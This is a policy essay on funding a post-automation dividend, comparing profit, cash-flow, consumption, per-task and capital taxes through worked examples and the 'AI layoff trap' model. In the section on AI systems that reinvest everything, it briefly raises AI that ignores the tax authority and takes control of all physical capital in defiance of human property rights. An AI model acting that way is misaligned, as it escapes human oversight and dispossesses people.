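A dividend could still bring the problem back, because it moves income from owners who save to recipients who spend. Imas notes that this effect does not depend on wages or services and occurs even in a fully automated economy. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) shows the same mechanism with wages in place of a dividend. It compares an economy where workers end up with about 40 per cent of income to one where new tasks bring their share back to about 60 per cent. Long-run output is somewhat lower in the second economy, since households that spend more accumulate less.

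The size of the effect can be calculated for a simple economy where machines do all the work. In this example, 100 machines produce 24 units a year, of which 15 are needed to replace wear. Owners spend 20 per cent of what they keep after tax, recipients spend 90 per cent of the dividend, and all saving goes into new machines.

| Dividend as a share of output | Recipients' consumption in the first year | Annual growth |
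|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.5% |
| 25% | 5.4 | 0% |
| 50% | 10.8 | −4.2% |

Without a dividend, owners save 19.2 units, more than enough to replace the worn-out machines. With a dividend of 25 per cent they save only 14.4, and the stock of machines stays constant only because recipients save the other 0.6 needed for replacement. A larger dividend would shrink the economy, and the 86 per cent that the national-accounts formula required in its first example would shrink it severely. That formula was for an economy whose owners left most of their profits unspent, but here owners spend their savings on machines.

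A dividend can be worthwhile even if it slows growth. Recipients would consume more with a dividend of 20 per cent than with one of 10 per cent for about 42 years, until faster growth under the smaller dividend closed the gap. A 60-year-old would probably choose the larger dividend, but their grandchildren might prefer the smaller one. Sachs and colleagues find that redistribution can ensure that every generation benefits from better robots, for example if the old pass some of their gains to the young.

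Imas concludes that the two kinds of model call for opposite policies. Income should go to people who will spend it if automation causes demand to collapse, but to people who will save it if automation reduces the stock of machines. He thinks that the sovereign wealth fund he prefers could support both spending and saving, since a family with shares has dividends to spend and assets that finance investment. This would work only if the fund or its members reinvested part of the returns. A fund that paid out everything to people who spent 90 per cent of it would reduce investment just as a tax-funded dividend does.

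### When sales depend on the dividend

A dividend is necessary to sustain demand only if owners would neither spend nor invest some of their money even if interest rates and prices fell, and if there are enough spare machines, land and power to produce what recipients would buy. This could happen as easily when owners lose confidence in an investment boom as when they already have all the goods they want.

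When the economy has no idle capacity, a basic income determines who consumes and how fast the economy grows, and the case for it rests on reducing poverty and on fairness. Saint-Paul's model is a partial exception, because a dividend there raises output even without idle capacity.

A government could tell which situation it was in from ordinary statistics. Idle factories, falling prices and interest rates near zero would point to a shortage of demand. High interest rates and rising prices for power and chips would point to ample demand, and the present boom in data-centre investment looks more like the second case. But an economy could move between the two within a few years, as America did in 2008. If demand were the only reason for a dividend, the government would have to cut it in every boom, even though people without wages would need it just as much.

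## Game theory: why a profit tax and a basic income do not slow automation

A dividend can replace some of the spending lost when firms stop paying wages. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, March 2026) concludes that neither the dividend nor the profit tax that pays for it would change how many jobs firms automate. In the paper's model, competing firms automate more than is good for the firms themselves, and only a tax on each automated task fully corrects this.

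### Seven firms and their customers

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, the players are N identical firms that sell to the same customers. At first, workers do every task, at a wage of w per task. AI can do each task equally well at a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Firms must also integrate AI into their business, and they start with the tasks where this is easiest. Once a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, so integration costs rise faster when k is higher.

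A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the wage from new work, transfers or other sources. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the products of this sector. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N. Its rivals lose the rest.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an AI cost of 30 per cent of the wage, workers who spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers who recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. If the wage and k are both 100 dollars and there are seven firms, automating a task saves a firm 70 dollars. The displaced worker loses 70 dollars of income and spends 35 dollars less in the sector, which costs each firm 5 dollars.

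A firm acting alone keeps automating until its saving, minus its own part of the lost sales, only just covers the cost of integration:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (70 − 5)/100 = 65%

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

α = (s − ℓ)/k = (70 − 35)/100 = 35%

With very many firms, each ignores almost all of the lost sales and automates 70 per cent of its tasks, twice the share they would choose together. The table gives the results in dollars, averaged over all tasks.

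| Tasks automated | Saving on wages after paying for AI | Lost sales | Integration cost | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 35% (firms choose together) | 24.5 | 12.3 | 6.1 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65% (seven firms) | 45.5 | 22.8 | 21.1 | +1.6 | 54.5 |
| 70% (very many firms) | 49 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 51 |

In the last row, owners earn exactly what they earned before AI existed, while workers have lost almost half their income.

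Owners can even end up worse off than before. Suppose there are two firms, integration is free, and AI costs 80 dollars a task, so automating a task saves 20 dollars. Each automated task also reduces the firms' combined sales by 35 dollars. A firm that automates alone gains 2.50 dollars a task, and its rival loses 17.50. If both automate, each loses 15 dollars. Whatever the rival does, a firm is 2.50 dollars better off automating than holding back, so both automate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

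An agreement among firms would reduce automation only at the firms that joined it. If four of the seven firms took one another's sales into account, those four would automate 50 per cent of their tasks and the other three would stay at 65 per cent. Each of the four would gain by breaking the agreement, and the others would find this hard to detect because firms cannot easily see how much of a rival's work is automated.

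### Why the profit tax cancels out

A profit tax at rate t leaves a firm with a fraction 1 − t of its profit. The level of automation that maximizes profit also maximizes that fraction of it, so the tax does not change how much the firm automates. In the example with seven firms, the last task a firm automates saves it 70 dollars, loses it 5 dollars in sales and costs 65 dollars to integrate. A 50 per cent tax halves these amounts to 35, 2.50 and 32.50 dollars, so the firm still breaks even on that task and stops at the same point.

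Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a capital income tax, which is misleading. Firms in their model deduct every cost in full, including the cost of integrating AI, and the model covers a single period, so there is no normal return for the government to tax. Their tax is closest to a cash-flow tax, and their result that it does not slow automation depends on the full deduction. If firms could deduct none of their integration costs, a 50 per cent tax would cut automation from 65 to 32.5 per cent of tasks. Real profit taxes usually let firms deduct investment over several years, so they fall between these cases.

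Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat the tax revenue as a fixed sum that workers receive and partly spend, which also leaves the firm's choice unchanged. But a dividend paid from a profit tax would fall whenever profits fell. This makes it equivalent to a scheme they study separately, in which every firm must share a fraction of its profits with workers. Their formula for that scheme is the same as before, except that N − λt(N − 1) replaces N. With seven firms and a 50 per cent tax, automation falls from 65 to about 64 per cent. Even a tax that took nearly all profit would only reduce it to 61 per cent. The profit tax therefore has little effect on automation when there are few firms, and none when there are very many.

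### Why a basic income adds only a constant

Suppose the government pays everyone 20 dollars. Somebody with a job now has 120 dollars, and somebody who has lost one has 50. The difference is still 70 dollars, as it was before the payment, so each automated task still costs the sector 35 dollars in sales. The basic income raises firms' sales, but by the same amount whether or not they automate another task.

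A basic income could even increase automation slightly. Higher sales attract new firms, and with more firms, each bears a smaller share of the sales lost to automation. If the number of firms doubled from 7 to 14, automation would rise from 65 to 67.5 per cent.

Wage insurance and severance pay differ from a basic income because only people who lose their jobs receive them. If wage insurance raised the income that displaced workers recover from 30 to 70 dollars, each automated task would reduce sales by 15 dollars instead of 35. The amount of automation that firms would choose together would rise from 35 to 55 per cent, and the amount they choose separately would rise from 65 to 68 per cent. Wage insurance narrows the gap between these two amounts by making automation less harmful, but it does not slow automation.

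Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that their result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs". Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, argues that this caveat should have been the headline. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, accepts that the trap is real but objects that the two economists define basic income as a constant, so their finding that it changes nothing follows from the definition. He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, wait for a good job or start a business, and would therefore recover more of their lost wages. In the model, this means a basic income would raise η.

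This is plausible, but his evidence for it is indirect. Santens cites a study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu of the yearly dividend Alaska has paid its residents since 1982. It found no effect on total employment and some increase in part-time work. That is evidence against the fear that people would stop working, but it does not show whether workers who lost their jobs to machines would find better ones. If a basic income did raise η, it would work like wage insurance, so firms would automate slightly more.

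Santens would not mind that, since he wants automation to go as fast as is safe. He blames the trap on the rule that people need a job to have an income, and he thinks a tax should share the gains from automation without discouraging it. One of his proposals would require public companies to issue about 1.5 per cent in new shares each year to a national fund. Like a profit tax, this would not affect automation, because existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the same profit.

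He also objects that the model treats human-made and machine-made goods as identical. It only tracks how much people spend, so it cannot represent a dividend that creates demand for what Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs.

### A tax on each automated task

A tax that charges people for the harm they do to others is called Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou. In this model the right amount for each automated task is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals:

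τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With seven firms that is 30 dollars. The firm's saving falls from 70 to 40 dollars, and its own lost sales reduce that by another 5 dollars. It then automates 35 per cent of its tasks, the share the firms would have chosen together.

The tax costs firms an average of 10.50 dollars per task, more than the 6.10 dollars they gain from automating the right amount. Unless the government returned some of the money, firms would be worse off than without AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. This would also reduce the harm, and so the tax. In the example, if each displaced worker received the tax on their old task, the tax would settle at 21 dollars and firms would automate 45.5 per cent of tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the tax to shrink further as people find new work.

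As a way to fund a basic income, the tax has a weakness that the Tax Policy Center describes for AI taxes in general. The more it slows automation, the less there is to tax. With seven firms, it could collect at most about 10.60 dollars per task, roughly a tenth of what firms used to pay in wages, and a tax of 65 dollars would stop automation and collect nothing. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of an economy where households differ in wealth.

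*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes taxes that make firms pay for the harm they cause from taxes that raise money to deal with it afterwards. A per-task tax does the first, and a profit tax can only do the second. Santens complains that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat a basic income and a tax as alternatives, although a basic income always needs a tax to pay for it. But the tax that best corrects automation may not be the one that best funds a basic income.

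A government would also have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, audits and records of AI purchases. They warn that firms could move automated work abroad, so countries might have to coordinate or charge a tax at the border, as some do for carbon emissions.

The tax works exactly in this model because each firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so there is only one possible outcome. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models automation that can be self-fulfilling, because firms act on what they expect other firms to do. In that model, a tax equal to the harm can lead either to firms rebuilding their human teams or to firms continuing to automate. If few human teams are left, the government may have to add temporary payments to start the rebuilding.

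### What the trap depends on

Owners spend some of their profits, which restores part of the lost sales. If owners spend a fraction h of their profits in the sector, each firm behaves as if there were N(1 − h) + h firms. With h at 20 per cent, the seven firms behave like 5.8 firms and automate 64 per cent of tasks instead of 65. With h at 50 per cent, they automate 61 per cent. The effect is small because each firm gets back only a fraction of what its owner spends, and with very many firms there is no effect.

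Falling wages restrain automation more. In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the wage falls by 50 cents for each percentage point of tasks that firms automate. The seven firms then automate about 44 per cent of tasks, compared with the 26 per cent they would choose if they decided together. But the people still in work earn less, so workers lose some income through lower pay instead of lost jobs.

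More capable AI widens the gap. If AI produces more than a worker did, a firm that automates can also take customers from its rivals. When every firm does this, the gains cancel out, but the extra automation remains. In this model, total spending does not rise with output, so more output lowers the price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that customers then get more goods for their money, a benefit the paper's measure of welfare leaves out.

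This also means that prices fall until customers buy everything, so the trap lowers revenue without leaving machines idle. Output falls only if wages or prices adjust slowly, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model. The case for a per-task tax therefore rests on protecting firms' profits and workers' incomes, which a government could also do in other ways.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a planner who cares about workers as well as owners, but that planner can only decide how much to automate and cannot pay anyone a dividend. In the example, a planner who gave workers' income at least a third of the total weight would ban all automation. A planner who could tax owners and pay workers would have much less reason to ban it.

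How much displaced workers recover matters more than why they recover so little. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) relays an argument by Takuma Kimura, who extended the model so that η, which measures how much displaced workers recover, depends on how much firms automate. Workers might recover less because more of them compete for the same jobs, or because working with AI has eroded their skills. Through competition for jobs, one firm has a small effect on every displaced worker, while through lost skills it has a large effect on only its own workers. If all firms are alike, these differences cancel out, and both cases lead to the same amount of automation and the same corrective tax.

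There is little sign of the trap in the data so far. It would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that job losses on the scale this would require have not happened. According to *The Capability Transfer*, AI was the main reason American employers gave for announced job cuts in each of the five months to July 2026, and accounted for 116,175 cuts that year. But announced cuts overall were 41 per cent lower than in 2025, and announced hiring was 37 per cent higher.

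### When machines can do nearly everything

Near the postlabour limit, AI would be cheap and easy to integrate, and firms might automate as much when deciding jointly as when deciding separately. In the example, firms as a group pay a worker 100 dollars and get 35 of it back as sales, so the worker costs them a net 65 dollars. If AI and its integration into the hardest task cost less than 65 dollars, firms would automate everything even if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's first proposition implies this whenever k is no larger than s − ℓ. Firms that decide separately would also automate everything, so a per-task tax would have nothing to correct.

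Suppose that AI costs 10 dollars a task and k has fallen to 20. Seven firms would automate every task whether they chose separately or together. A per-task tax of up to 65 dollars would raise money without changing this, but a higher tax would make firms employ people to do work that machines do more cheaply. A profit tax would raise money without having that effect, whatever its rate, provided that firms could deduct their costs in full. Its failure to slow automation is a defect earlier on, but becomes an advantage once the government wants the machines to run and only needs a share of the profits.

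A per-task tax would also become harder to define. An automated task is easy to count when somebody used to do it for a wage, but much of an automated economy's output would come from work that no person had ever done, such as testing a billion possible drugs in a data centre. The government would have to tax computing power or machines instead, which would discourage investment in them.

The gap may not close as easily as this example suggests. The 35 dollars of lost sales depends on displaced workers recovering 30 per cent of their pay and spending only half of their income in the sector. Once AI had replaced nearly all labour, there would be few new jobs, and across the whole economy people spend much more than half of their income. If displaced workers recovered nothing and had each spent 90 dollars of a 100-dollar wage, a worker would cost firms as a group only 10 dollars, net of those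 sales. With AI still at 10 dollars and k at 20, the seven firms would automate everything if they chose separately and nothing if they chose together.

But that calculation assumes that firms can keep their customers only by employing them. If the government instead taxed firms and paid the same person a dividend of 100 dollars, that person would still spend 90. Firms as a group would be worse off only by the cost of the machines, 10 dollars for the AI and an average of 10 for integrating it, and some of that would be income for the owners of other firms. In return, the person would have the same income without doing the job.

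## Tax theory: profits, capital income, wages or consumption

A government that wants to pay everyone a dividend could tax profits, all income from capital, wages or consumption. Korinek and Lockwood think the split between wage and consumption taxes matters little today. Most households live on wages, so both taxes reach much the same people. As labour's share of income falls towards zero, wage taxes stop raising money, and the choice among the other three strongly affects how many machines firms build.

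### Support tied to work

Before replacing wages, a government could try to support them. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the government pays a fraction s of every firm's wage bill and covers the cost with a fixed-sum tax on capitalists. A cut in payroll taxes has the same effect. If machines do a fraction J of all tasks, workers then receive this share of output:

(1 − J)/(1 − s)

With J at 0.40, a 20 per cent subsidy raises workers' income from 60 to 75 per cent of output. Workers spend all of it, so demand rises. The subsidy also restrains inflation, because it lowers firms' labour costs without cutting workers' pay or raising prices. In a slump, the higher sales encourage firms to invest. At full employment, however, workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms invest less.

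Fornaro and Wolf study a small rise in automation. Extending their formula towards the postlabour limit shows how the effect fades.

| Tasks done by machines | Workers' income, no subsidy | Workers' income, 20% subsidy | Subsidy that would keep workers' income at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% | 83% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.25% | 98% |

The same 20 per cent subsidy adds 15 percentage points to workers' share of output in the first row and a quarter of a point in the last. A much higher subsidy would lead firms to hire people for work that machines do better. At 98 per cent, a firm would pay only two cents of each dollar of wages. Fornaro and Wolf avoid this problem by assuming that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate.

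A government might still want to pay people for working. Korinek and Lockwood cite an argument by Korinek and Juelfs that this makes sense only if work has benefits people ignore when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or daily structure. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the same payment whether or not they work.

Wages also disappear as a source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

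(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people change their hours when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, 9.5 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and 1 per cent when it is 1 per cent.

A government may need to tax both wages and profits for a while. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a monopoly selling AI that replaces some workers and makes others more valuable. At first, the monopoly's profit is too small to support the replaced workers, so the government must also tax the other workers' wages. As AI becomes more productive, the profit eventually exceeds the cost of this support, and a profit tax is enough.

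### One investment under two taxes

Suppose an investor spends 100 on a robot that brings in 105 a year later and then wears out. The normal return is 5 per cent, and the tax rate is 50 per cent.

If an investor puts in 100 and earns 5 after a year, a 50 per cent capital income tax takes half of the 5 and cuts the return to 2.5 per cent. A cash-flow tax at the same rate lets the investor deduct the whole 100 at once, which brings a refund of 50 and leaves a net outlay of 50. A year later the government takes half of the 105 and the investor keeps the other 52.5, so the return on the net outlay is still 5 per cent.

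| The robot brings in | Return without tax | Return after capital income tax | Return after cash-flow tax | State's gain above the normal return, cash-flow tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 0 |
| 108 | 8% | 4% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 120 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 7.5 |

An investor who can earn 5 per cent elsewhere would buy the robot in the middle row with no tax or with a cash-flow tax, but not with a capital income tax. The cash-flow tax therefore doesn't prevent any worthwhile investment, even at a rate of 80 per cent.

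Economists call the state a silent partner in this arrangement because it puts up half of the money, receives half of the proceeds and has no say in running the business. If the robot earns only the normal return, so does the state. If it earns more, the state also gets half of the excess, which is economic rent. An investor who wants to invest 100 of their own money can buy two robots, pay 100 after the refunds and receive 105 after tax, the same as from buying one robot without the tax. But nobody can double a patent or a plot of land in this way, so the tax falls on rent.

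This result holds only if the state shares losses as well as gains. Suppose investors put 100 into each of ten start-ups, nine fail completely and one returns 1,050. Together the investments earn 5 per cent, which is only the normal return, although the winner made a profit of 950. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax with full refunds, the investors put in 500 after tax and receive 525, so they still earn 5 per cent. If the government instead took half of the winner's profit and refunded nothing for the others, the investors would have 575 left of their 1,000. Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments find it difficult to treat gains and losses alike. They also warn that a high return may be a reward for risk rather than rent.

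The government must also stop firms from deducting interest. Suppose the investor borrows the remaining 50 at 5 per cent and deducts the interest of 2.50, which saves 1.25 in tax. The investor would then break even on a robot that brought in only 102.5, so the tax system would subsidise investments that return less than the interest rate. Korinek and Lockwood note that American firms can already face a negative effective tax on debt-financed investment when they deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out and deduct interest as well.

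Finally, the rate has to stay the same. If the government refunds half of the purchase and then raises the rate to 60 per cent, the investor gets back only 42 after putting in 50. Governments are strongly tempted to do this, a dilemma Hemel (2024) describes in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*. In a standard theory, the best tax on capital is zero before people have decided how much to save and 100 per cent afterwards, since a tax cannot change decisions already made. Investors who expect the government to reason this way would build fewer machines from the start.

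The state can also tax rent by taxing only profits above a set threshold, as in the excess-profit taxes that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the robot that brings in 120 has an excess profit of 15, and a 50 per cent tax takes 7.5, the same as the state's gain in the table. This tax needs no refund for the purchase, but the government has to know the normal return. If it sets the threshold at 3 per cent, it taxes part of the normal return and discourages some investment.

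### From silent partner to shareholder

A public fund that paid for half of every new investment and received half of the proceeds would have the same cash flows as a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, but the state's ownership would be explicit. If the fund bought shares at the full market price, it would earn the normal return, which would add little to a public dividend if the government had borrowed the money to buy them. The public would get much richer only if the fund started with its own money, bought shares before their price reflected the success of AI, or received shares for free.

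The effect of giving the fund free shares depends on whether companies do so once or every year. If every company handed over half of its shares once, and investors believed this would never happen again, the return on new investment would remain 5 per cent. If companies handed over 2.5 per cent every year, as in the older Altman plan, an investment of 100 that grew to 105 would leave its owner with 0.975 × 105, or about 102.4. That is a return of 2.4 per cent, much as under a 50 per cent capital income tax. The state would receive new shares each year without paying for any of the new machines. Santens's proposed annual share issue of 1.5 per cent would have a similar but smaller effect. The layoff-trap model leaves this effect out because nobody in it has to decide whether to save.

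Shares can also carry votes, which give the holder some control over a company, whereas a silent partner receives only money. Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (2026) describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for the most important AI firms to pay a new tax in stock. The stock would go to a public trust, along with limited powers over how the companies are run. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* supports taxes of this kind partly because they would give democratic institutions more control over the economy.

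Korinek and Lockwood favour public funds and universal basic capital as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but wages remain and people need less support. If AI replaces most workers, revenue from wage taxes collapses while the shares rise in value. The insurance is worth most when the shares are bought early, while the outcome is still uncertain.

Individual saving is a weaker way to achieve the same end. In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) propose helping households save more, especially those that own little, so that they share in the returns to capital. They intend this to complement other policies. Most people save out of wages, so the policy could help only those who had time to build up savings before losing their jobs.

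### When competition leaves no rent

If many firms own equally good robots, each robot earns only the normal return. Under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax, the state contributes 50 towards a robot costing 100 through the tax deduction. The 52.5 it later collects only repays that 50 with interest, leaving nothing for a dividend.

The exception is machines that firms built before the tax began, since the state never helped to pay for them. Suppose machines worth 100 produce 24 a year and firms spend 15 of that replacing worn-out ones. A new 50 per cent cash-flow tax would raise half of the remaining 9, or 4.5 a year, which is 19 per cent of output. At a 9 per cent return, that income is worth 50, so the government has in effect taken half of the existing machines. The tax could therefore fund a substantial dividend even without any economic rent, but the money would come from a one-off levy on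 existing wealth, and any hint of a second levy would frighten investors.

Some rent would probably remain. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 per cent of global income, and they see little sign of this share rising soon. Even a tax that took all of this income could pay for a dividend of only about 5 per cent of output. They expect the share to grow very large only if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world.

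Market power could create much more rent, but it is hard to say who would collect it. *Rethinking Taxation for the Age of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI might become a cheap commodity while the rents go to the owners of proprietary data. A tax aimed at AI companies would then miss those rents. With a cash-flow tax on every firm, the government would not have to guess who collects the rents, but it would still miss any that companies moved abroad. This is a particular worry for countries that import their AI, the case *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* considers.

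### Should the government tax the normal return?

If rents are small, a government may want to tax the normal return as well. In the mid-1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each concluded that the best tax rate on that return is zero in the long run. The main reason is that the tax compounds, so it falls more heavily on consumption further in the future. At a 5 per cent return, a 50 per cent capital income tax reduces what a saver can buy by 2.4 per cent after one year, 51 per cent after 30 years and 91 per cent after a century.

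Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, explains why workers can end up paying for a tax on capital income. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means they will keep a machine only if it earns 10 per cent before tax. They let the stock of machines shrink until the remaining ones earn that much. Savers then earn 5 per cent again, but workers have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. Albrecht was replying to Trammell and Patel, who want a global, progressive tax on capital. He argues that global coordination would stop owners from moving machines abroad but not from saving less.

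This is a good argument as long as production needs workers. Once it doesn't, there are no wages to reduce, but the tax does more damage to growth. Today the return on machines rises as they become scarcer relative to workers, which eventually stops them from becoming scarcer still. In a fully automated economy the return would not rise, so the tax would slow growth permanently. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would be much less efficient than it is now, but still consider it essential for limiting inequality.

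Suppose, as before, that 100 machines produce 9 a year after wear. Suppose also that owners value next year's consumption at 96 per cent of this year's, that their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume, and that recipients spend the whole dividend. Growth is then 0.96 × (1 + the owners' return after tax) − 1. The share of income that owners save now depends on their return, whereas the earlier example held it fixed.

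| Tax | Dividend in the first year | Annual growth | Dividend after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income tax, 25% | 2.25 | 2.5% | 4.7 |
| Capital income tax, 50% | 4.5 | 0.3% | 5.0 |
| Cash-flow tax, 50% | 2.2 | 4.6% | 8.5 |

The cash-flow tax at first funds about the same dividend as the lower capital income tax, but after 30 years it funds one almost twice as large. Its cost falls on people who own machines when it begins, and their consumption immediately drops by half. Under a 25 per cent capital income tax, their consumption would hardly change at first.

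Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning challenged the zero-tax result in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020). They proved that, in Judd's model, the best long-run tax on capital is positive, and substantial, if owners of capital are fairly unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another. Such owners respond to the prospect of higher taxes by saving more now to protect their later consumption, so the government can gain by promising that the tax will rise. If owners are more willing to shift consumption, the best tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries. In Chamley's model, which caps the tax rate, Straub and Werning found conditions under which the tax should stay at the cap forever.

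Korinek and Lockwood agree with Chamley and Judd on the normal return, although on a different problem they treat a low willingness to shift consumption over time as the most realistic case. Their proof also assumes that rich and poor people spread their spending over time in the same way and that nobody has trouble borrowing. Mian, Straub and Sufi find that the rich save a far larger share of their income, which contradicts the first assumption. Owners who accumulate wealth for its own sake may keep saving even if the return falls.

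The dispute over taxing the normal return matters more as capital's share of income grows. When wages make up 60 per cent of income, a government can exempt the normal return and still raise plenty of money. When capital earns everything, exempting the normal return may mean exempting most of the economy's income, but taxing it would slow the growth on which future dividends depend. To reduce the damage, Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending. About half of what people leave behind is money they had saved in case they lived longer.

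### Taxing what people buy

A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't reduce the return on saving. With a 100 per cent tax on purchases, 100 buys goods worth 50 today. If it is saved for a year at 5 per cent, it buys goods worth 52.5, which is still 5 per cent more. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax of τ/(1 + τ) on wages and existing wealth, so in an economy without wages it taxes only existing wealth.

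A consumption tax is closely related to a cash-flow tax. A cash-flow tax on all firms applies to their sales minus their wages and purchases, including purchases of new machines. If there are no wages, the tax base for the whole economy is the value of consumer goods.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a high enough consumption tax could make everyone's consumption almost equal without reducing investment. For example, if one of ten people owned everything, the government could tax purchases and pay the revenue to all ten equally.

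| Consumption tax | Units each of the other nine can buy | Units the owner can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 82 |
| 100% | 5 | 55 |
| 300% | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| 900% | 9 | 19 |

A consumption tax of 900 per cent would make shoppers pay ten times what the seller receives, and people would try hard to avoid it by bartering, smuggling or making things at home. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that if such problems limit the consumption tax, the government should tax the normal return a little as well. They also suggest higher rates on goods used alongside activities that are hard to tax. For comparison, they estimate that a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could replace all current American taxes.

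Their model assumes that all saving becomes investment, so nothing goes unsold, but in a slump some saving is left unspent. Suppose that owners earn 100, invest 20, spend 20 on consumption and leave 60 unspent, and that recipients spend all of their dividend. A 75 per cent profit tax would give recipients 75, and owners would spend a fifth of the remaining 25, so households would buy the 80 units that firms do not. If firms could deduct their investment, the rate would have to be 94 per cent to raise the same amount. In theory the equivalent consumption tax is 300 per cent. If owners keep buying 20 units, they pay 80 including tax, and recipients can buy the other 60. But if owners keep their total spending at 20, they get only 5 units, recipients get 15, and total sales are no higher than before.

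A consumption tax supports demand only if owners draw on their savings to pay it, while a profit tax collects money they would have saved as well as money they would have spent. If the dividend's main purpose were to prevent a slump, this would be a strong reason to prefer a profit tax. If machines were already running at full capacity, a consumption tax would have the advantage because it reduces owners' consumption without discouraging investment.

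Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax with an equal dividend causes no inefficiency in a simple, fully automated economy. But people who save more would still come to own a growing share of the capital, along with the power that goes with it. A progressive consumption tax could counter this, but if the rich expected a later government to cut the rate, they would delay spending until it did.

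### When AI systems reinvest everything

Neither a consumption tax nor a cash-flow tax raises anything from a company that never pays out its income. This matters most in Korinek and Lockwood's hypothetical economy, where an AI system owns the machines and keeps adding to them. They propose taxing the system's capital directly and treat the tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. A higher tax lets people consume more now but leaves less capital to grow.

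In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4 per cent a year. The AI's productivity makes no difference because faster growth has two effects that cancel out. It makes postponing consumption more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, which gives them less reason to postpone it. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years, the second effect is stronger, and the best rate rises to about 11 per cent when the machine stock grows by 20 per cent a year before tax.

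If the economy starts with 120 units of machines, a 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8 units in the first year, and the payment then grows by about 15 per cent a year. An 11 per cent tax gives them 13.2 units in the first year, but the payment grows by only about 7 per cent a year. The smaller tax pays more from the fifteenth year onwards, though people who need the dividend to buy food might reasonably prefer the larger one.

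Korinek and Lockwood think corporate income tax could be a starting point, since it already applies to non-human legal entities. But current rules try to exempt the normal return on capital through deductions for interest and depreciation, while a harvesting tax would have to tax that return. It would also work only if AI systems obeyed the tax authority. Growiec and colleagues point out that no redistribution policy would matter if AI took control of all physical capital and ignored human property rights.

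### Tokens, robots and compute

Many politicians prefer taxes on AI itself. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a tax on tokens, the small units of data that language models process, according to Michel (2026) in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, which opposes such taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce it through their existing systems for overseeing compute, and that it would raise money in the country where people use AI, wherever the company keeps its servers. The technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, that a tax on AI use mostly makes foreign models more attractive. The surcharge partly answers this objection, but only if the government can also charge foreign models.

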